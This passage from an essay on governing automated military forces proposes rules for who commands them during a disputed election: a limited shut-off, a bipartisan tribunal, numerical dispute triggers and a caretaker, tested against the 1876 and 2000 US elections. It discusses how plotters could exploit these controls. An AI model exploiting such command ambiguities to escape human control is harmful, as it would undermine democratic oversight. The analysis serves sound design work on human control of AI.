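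For that reason the shut-off should return the machines to guard duty instead of disabling them. It could stop them from attacking, arresting politicians or entering a legislature, but still let them protect a counting office. It should also expire after two or three days unless a second institution renews it. Defence against foreign attack would need a separate chain of command, and a determined plotter would try to exploit it by calling the other claimant a foreign agent.

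Governments have begun to endorse human control of AI in general terms. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always control AI. Nothing binding had followed by early December.

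Even a binding promise of that kind would leave the succession problem open. A treaty could require a human to approve every use of force without specifying which human, so either claimant could meet the requirement.

### Who may call a succession unclear?

All of these safeguards depend on somebody deciding that they apply. If any claimant can make that decision, every loser will invoke them. If it belongs to the sitting president, a president who has been defeated will invoke them and may then stay in charge during the confusion.

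Sumner disagreed with Ritner that the crowd in the Pennsylvania senate was an insurrection, and called it politics. Tyler had to make the same judgement in Rhode Island, where both governments appealed to him. He answered cautiously, but he addressed King as governor, which did much to settle who held the office. In 1849, in a case that grew out of the rebellion, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to choose between the two governments and left such questions to Congress and the president. An automated force cannot be neutral about whether a dispute exists, because it has to rely on somebody's word that there is one.

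A numerical test is harder to abuse. The rule could treat a result as unclear if the lead is below 0.05 percent of the votes. Bush's first lead in Florida, 1,784 votes, was about 0.03 percent, so it would have counted as unclear. Kenya's 2007 election would not have, because the commission's figures, though worthless, put Kibaki more than 200,000 votes ahead. Forgers who knew the threshold would add enough votes to pass it.

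Another test is whether two public bodies with a legal role in the count have declared different winners. The disputes in Côte d'Ivoire in 2010 and Oregon in 1876 would have met this test. A party that controls one of the bodies can manufacture such a conflict, so somebody must be able to dismiss a sham conflict.

Any test will make mistakes, and even a good one can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose losers reject the results of 200 out of 1,000 elections, roughly the rate that International IDEA found, and ten of those 200 have no clear winner. A good test might catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag one in ten of the other 190. It would then open 28 disputes, 19 of them over elections with a clear winner.

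A stricter test would raise fewer false alarms but miss more cases like Kenya's. It seems better to accept some false alarms and limit the harm they do. A false alarm should delay an honest winner's full control over the force by only a few weeks, and it should give a dishonest loser nothing except a hearing. Opening a dispute should never extend the outgoing president's term.

### A combined design

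The following rule puts the pieces together for a country with two main parties:

1. A year before each election, each party names two judges to a tribunal. The four must agree on a fifth judge, several substitutes, and a caretaker who will never hold office again.
2. If no dispute opens, the force obeys the person whom the official certificate names, from noon on inauguration day.
3. A dispute opens automatically if two public bodies with a legal part in the count declare different winners, or if the deciding lead is below 0.05 percent. In any other case, four of the five judges must vote to open it. Four can also close a dispute that they consider a sham.
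4. While a dispute is open, the force protects people, ballots and public buildings, and keeps private armed groups away from them. It takes no order against a claimant, court or legislature. Any other use of weapons at home needs three of five keys, and a court can forbid it.
5. The tribunal chooses the winner by three votes. Before it does, both houses can adopt another method if most members of each party agree.
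6. If there is no winner by noon on inauguration day, the force obeys the caretaker for at most 30 days. The tribunal must then vote, and the force obeys whoever gets three votes.

Because the tribunal needs four votes to open or close a dispute, neither party's judges can do either with only the fifth judge's help. A president who has clearly lost could still open a dispute by persuading a friendly official to declare a different winner, and two loyal judges could stop the tribunal from closing it. But the other three could decide against the president the same week, and the president's command would end at noon in any case.

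The design has an obvious bias towards established parties. A party as new as Samoa's FAST would have had no judges on the tribunal.

In 1876, the rule would have worked as follows:

- **Late 1875.** The parties choose their judges before anyone knows that Oregon has an ineligible elector. David Davis might well have become the fifth. If he had later left for the Senate, a substitute whom both sides had approved would have replaced him, instead of a choice among Republicans.
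- **6 December 1876.** A dispute opens automatically. Oregon's governor has certified Cronin, while the secretary of state's canvass shows that Watts won, and that one vote decides the presidency.
- **December to March.** The tribunal has 88 days, compared with about a month for the real Commission. The force guards the returns in Florida and Louisiana, and keeps the rifle clubs away from both sets of officials.
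- **4 March 1877.** If the tribunal has not decided, a caretaker takes over. Democrats in the House cannot use the threat of an empty presidency to win concessions, and Republicans cannot count on Ferry.

The tribunal would still have had to choose between accepting the state boards' decisions and investigating them. The force would also have started protecting people a month after election day, too late for voters who had stayed at home in fear. A fifth judge acceptable to both parties might have made the losers resent the result less, but nobody could have called it correct.

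The worst failure would have come after the tribunal named a president. The force would then have obeyed that president, who could have withdrawn it from Columbia and New Orleans as Hayes withdrew the federal troops.

The election of 2000 would have gone differently:

- **8 November 2000.** A dispute opens the day after the vote, because Bush's lead is below the threshold. The tribunal has 73 days until inauguration.
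- **Mid-November.** The tribunal decides which ballots to examine and what counts as a vote. This is the design's best moment. Neither side yet knows that the overvotes favour Gore, so the judges can settle the standard before they know whom it will help.
- **November to January.** Counters across Florida apply that standard to about 175,000 ballots. The force has almost nothing to do, since nobody is threatening anyone.
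- **20 January 2001.** If the count has run late, a caretaker governs for up to 30 days, in place of Speaker Hastert.

A full review might have put Gore ahead, but by fewer votes than the likely error in the count. The judges would still have had to pick a winner, probably by three to two.

The country would also have needed a constitutional amendment first. Florida's electors had to vote on 18 December, long before the tribunal's deadline, and the U.S. Supreme Court could have stopped the tribunal's count as it stopped Florida's. The machines would then have had two authorities to follow, and the six lines don't rank one above the other. An amendment could put the tribunal's ruling beyond review, but then no court could correct a tribunal that one party had taken over.
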